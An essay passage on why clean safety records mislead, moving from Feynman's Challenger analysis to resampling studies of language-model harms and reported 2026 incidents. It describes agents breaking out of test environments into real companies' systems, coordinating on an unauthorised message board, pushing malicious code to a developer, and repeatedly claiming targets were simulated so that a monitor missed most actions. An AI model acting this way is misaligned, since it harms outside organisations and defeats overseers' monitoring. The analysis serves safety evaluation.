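A clean record can also make the next attempt more dangerous by changing how people behave. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

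The shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last, far too few to tell whose estimate was right. If the risk was 1 in 100 per mission, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. The managers' figure made the same record almost certain, so the record favoured their figure only slightly. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman's main complaint was that officials kept accepting a risk because they had got away with it before. He compared this to Russian roulette, where a safe first shot "is little comfort for the next". Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and the design did not allow for any erosion, so each of those flights was a near miss. But on one flight the erosion was only a third as deep as it had to be for the seal to fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if an ordinary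 load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA dropped the doubling requirement. It then kept its record clean by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed", Feynman wrote.

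He still used past experience to estimate risk. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He took the fall as a sign that engineers had fixed many of the early faults, and guessed that at least one surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Unlike the managers, who counted flights that came back, he counted engine troubles, which allowed him to make this estimate.

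### Whether any record could count against the warnings

These arguments look very convenient to someone who thinks AI is safe, because a model's misbehavior would confirm the warnings, while its good behavior could be dismissed on the grounds that it may be pretending or that the next model will be different. A reader of Alexander's asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless, and nothing in the story answers that. People who expect the Rapture could use the same story to excuse every predicted date that passes.

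Mechanize makes this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Mechanize says that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with it all along. It calls a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

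Mechanize also doubts that there is a single threshold. It expects a long middle stage in which AI resembles Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. Companies could find and fix problems during that stage, as they did with cars and planes. If so, the drug story is the wrong model, because AI would cause smaller, visible harms before it caused a catastrophe.

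The charge is strong, but it also applies to Mechanize's own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models behaving badly, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize answers that people do such things too, and that the cases therefore support a theory that AI has human drives. Since human drives can produce kindness or blackmail, that theory would also have fit the evidence whether models behaved well or badly.

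A pessimist can reply by saying in advance how fast a clean record should lower the estimate. The rules of probability require it to fall at least somewhat. In the ten-step example, the first step has a 9% chance of proving that the threshold exists, which would raise the estimate from 90% to 100%, and a 91% chance of being safe, which would lower it to 89%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 90%. So anyone who would treat catching a model planning a takeover as strong confirmation must treat years without catching one as at least some evidence against the danger. How much those years count depends on how likely people were to catch such a model if it existed.

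Mortality tables fix the expected rate of human deaths in advance. Someone who said every year that Fidel Castro might die was not refuted when Castro reached 90, but if he had reached 150, the tables would have been in doubt. AI has no such tables, and forecasters can choose whether to count years, computing power or something else. Still, committing to a forecast determines how far they must lower their estimate as safe steps accumulate. The person in the ten-step example must lower their estimate to 47% after nine safe steps and abandon the prediction after ten. Someone who had spread the same 90% over twenty steps would still be at 82% after ten. Either forecast is defensible at the start, but switching from the first to the second after the tenth safe step is not, and nobody could prove the switch without a written forecast.

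Institutions seldom make such commitments. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

The test works less well for the treacherous turn. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to behave perfectly until it can win may honestly say in advance that good behaviour will not lower their estimate of the risk at all. That forecast is consistent, but they then need to name other evidence that would change their estimate, such as a reliable way of reading a model's aims from its internal workings. People who say "fine so far" also need to say which failure, short of a catastrophe, would change their minds.

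## What re-running AI systems shows about safety records

Critics of Taleb can object that alternative histories are imaginary, and that anyone can imagine bad ones. Someone who thinks a trader's good year was luck can describe how a jump in interest rates would have ruined him, and the trader can describe a year in which he made twice as much. Nobody can run the year again, so they can only argue about whose story sounds more plausible.

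With AI models, people can settle some of these arguments by experiment. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, usually by a weighted random draw, so it may answer the same request differently each time. Researchers can save everything the model has read and written up to some point and run it from there a thousand times, which they call resampling. These runs are alternative histories in Taleb's sense, and researchers can count how many end badly.

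### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this with 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that would get people to reveal their bank details. They gave the requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests, without using any tricks to get around that training. Each model first answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. It then gave 10,000 randomly drawn answers to the same request, and another model judged which were harmful.

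| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who sent Llama-3.1-8B each of the 313 requests once would have seen about five harmful answers. With 10,000 tries per request, about 232 of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Short tests can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each had answered every request about 1,000 times, after which Llama looked worse.

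Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one in a batch of 10,000 about 63% of the time. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but even a low rate of false flags can greatly raise the share of batches with at least one flagged answer.

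Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and count each harmful answer at a discount:

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each appearance then has a weight of 1/10,000, the ratio of the original's rate to the unsafe version's. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer turns up about 50 times, and 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 100,000. Five hundred samples from the original would almost certainly not have included the answer, and by the rule of three they would have shown only that the rate was below 0.6%.

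The more efficient method also let them test the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and a paraphrase of it had a 19% chance. So the alternative histories of a safe conversation include those where the user chose slightly different words. These were small models answering single questions, and the exact rates probably don't carry over to larger systems that reason and act over many steps.

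### Forecasting the worst request

A company would like to know about rare failures before it releases a model to millions of people. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would draw out a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test records only a pass or a fail. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

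They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the factor is two-thirds. The first two rows would come from a test, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | ln p for the riskiest request | Its chance of a harmful answer (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
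| 1,000 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −2.0 | 13% |

The forecasts extended a trend fitted to the ten riskiest requests in each test. When forecasting misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the models and test sizes tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

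A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a company learns even less about the next 90,000 requests from a clean test of 900. The method assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of requests, and Jones and colleagues never checked it on more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

### The model that stopped

Both studies used questions that researchers had prepared. In 2026, resampling was applied to real incidents for which companies had complete transcripts.

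In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic then searched its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

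One of them, an unreleased research model, realised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. It was the newest of the three models and the only one that did what Anthropic most wanted. In July Anthropic found this encouraging and thought it fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better, but said it needed more tests to be confident.

In September Anthropic published those tests. Researchers returned the model to the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs. Anthropic said the good ending might have been lucky. In July it had been encouraged by the one history it had seen, which is the mistake Taleb warned about.

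The 5.5% covers only ten actions, and the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the attack in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If whatever kept it going at one step also kept it going at the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Assessors of driverless cars face the same difficulty when failures come in streaks.

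Researchers can also change one detail and see whether the outcome changes, which Taleb could only imagine doing. The research model never backed off when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. When they changed the instructions to let it quit a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time, soon after its original target went offline. A better way to quit might therefore have prevented the real incident.

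Claude Mythos 5, which had released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to this plan, clearer signs of a real network raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet kept it from following the original plan. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it in 90% of re-runs when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

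In these results, chance seems to affect the outcome both at every query and when a company trains a model. When re-run from the same point, the same model sometimes stopped but usually didn't, and different models stopped at very different rates.

### A low count and a high rate

Re-runs of an incident start after the model has gone far wrong. To see how often models would go that far wrong from the beginning, Anthropic built a separate, simulated exercise that couldn't be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

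These rates look hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first review, which found harm in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the two figures answer different questions:

chance of harm per run = chance that the situation arises × chance of harm once it does

If every model behaved as Mythos 5 did in the simulation, six harmful runs would mean that the dangerous situation came up about once in 19,000 runs. That is plausible, because the situation required a mistaken internet connection, a model that had heard it was in a simulation, and usually a task the model could not finish as intended. A customer using the same model for work that created this situation once in 100 runs would see harm about once in 125 runs.

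The 82% comes from tests in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create such conditions, so the figure isn't a forecast for ordinary use either.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring the second factor in real conditions, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those ten, out of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run of Mythos 5 would have had a 79% chance of being clean, and three independent runs would have had about a 49% chance of all being clean.

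### What turned up once companies looked

Until July 2026, Anthropic's record on break-ins during tests was clean because nobody had searched the transcripts for them. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The first review found three incidents in about a day. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowing them to 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

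That is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, much stronger than the silence before July. Finding all four incidents again suggests that the search works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

A search can go wrong. Researchers ran another of Anthropic's monitors on the old transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted the claim. When they removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A company relying on the first result would probably have recorded a clean run.

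Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. When Mythos 5 was shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history, it judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. Classifying the same incidents as configuration errors rather than misalignment gives a company a better alignment record.

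Other organisations also found more cases when they searched. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident had uncovered further escapes from containment, though sources believed none of those agents had left the company's own network. AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026), however, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations.

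Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of four, because Mills's figure includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have hurt anyone. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs designed so that it could not succeed without escaping, and at that rate 670,000 runs would produce about 10,000 incidents. The count depends on what people agree to call a failure, as it did with NASA's turbine blades.

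The burst of reports in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence that models suddenly got worse, because some of the reports came from people looking harder.

### Near misses that pass for successes

People may not learn from an incident even after finding it. In the most serious AISI case, Mythos 5 tried to get a software developer unconnected to the test to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. One could record this as a failure of the model or as a non-event.

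Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University published experiments in 2008 on how people judge near misses. Participants read about a manager who had skipped checks before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. The mission either went well, developed a fault but survived by luck, or was destroyed by the same fault. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose craft was lost. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through similar weather before were more willing to drive on, even though the odds of damage were the same for everyone.

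The earlier escapes made people more comfortable with a risk that had not changed, much as the partly eroded seals had reassured the shuttle officials.

A near miss can be good news if a safeguard worked as designed. An attack that fails because a developer read the code before accepting it is less worrying than one that fails by chance. But AISI had not arranged for the developer to be there, and another developer might have been less careful. METR took a more cautious view of two near misses of its own, in which human attackers stole access to public models and probed its systems. It spent more on security afterward, although little came of either incident.

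### Safeguards and newer models

Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it puts on its public models. Researchers then applied those safeguards to the old transcripts and found that Claude Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A separate filter in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes experts who also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. People who say "fine so far" can fairly reply that the public uses models with these protections, so the public record should count as evidence about the whole system, safeguards included. But that makes it weaker evidence of how the model would behave if the safeguards failed.

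The newer models did better than Mythos 5, but the improvement was uneven. In the simulated exercise, their rates of 31% and 33% were higher than the 21% and 22% of the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so almost any model looks good compared with it. The improvement was clearer in a different simulation, which tested whether models would try to leave a restricted environment, with rates of 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic re-ran the research model's transcript from the point where it had stopped, Mythos 5.1 backed off about 14% of the time and Opus 5 never did.

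Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view from an experiment that came close to re-running the training. Researchers took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. This version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The result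 supports the idea that training causes improvement, but doesn't rule out test awareness as another cause.

### What a re-run holds fixed

A re-run varies the model's choices but not the world's response to them. In Anthropic's longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the replies of the computers under attack. Resampling Mythos 5 can show how often it would send malicious code to a developer, but not how often a developer would accept it, which could matter more for a catastrophe.

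Another problem with simulations is that a model is right when it says "this isn't real". In Anthropic's version, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason to doubt that such models would behave well in reality. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, since it gave the same excuse on the real internet.

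Resampling also requires a model that has already been trained and a situation to start from. Anthropic had a transcript of its research model recognising a real company, so it could re-run the model from that moment. But before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within the rules, so it had no reason to re-run one.
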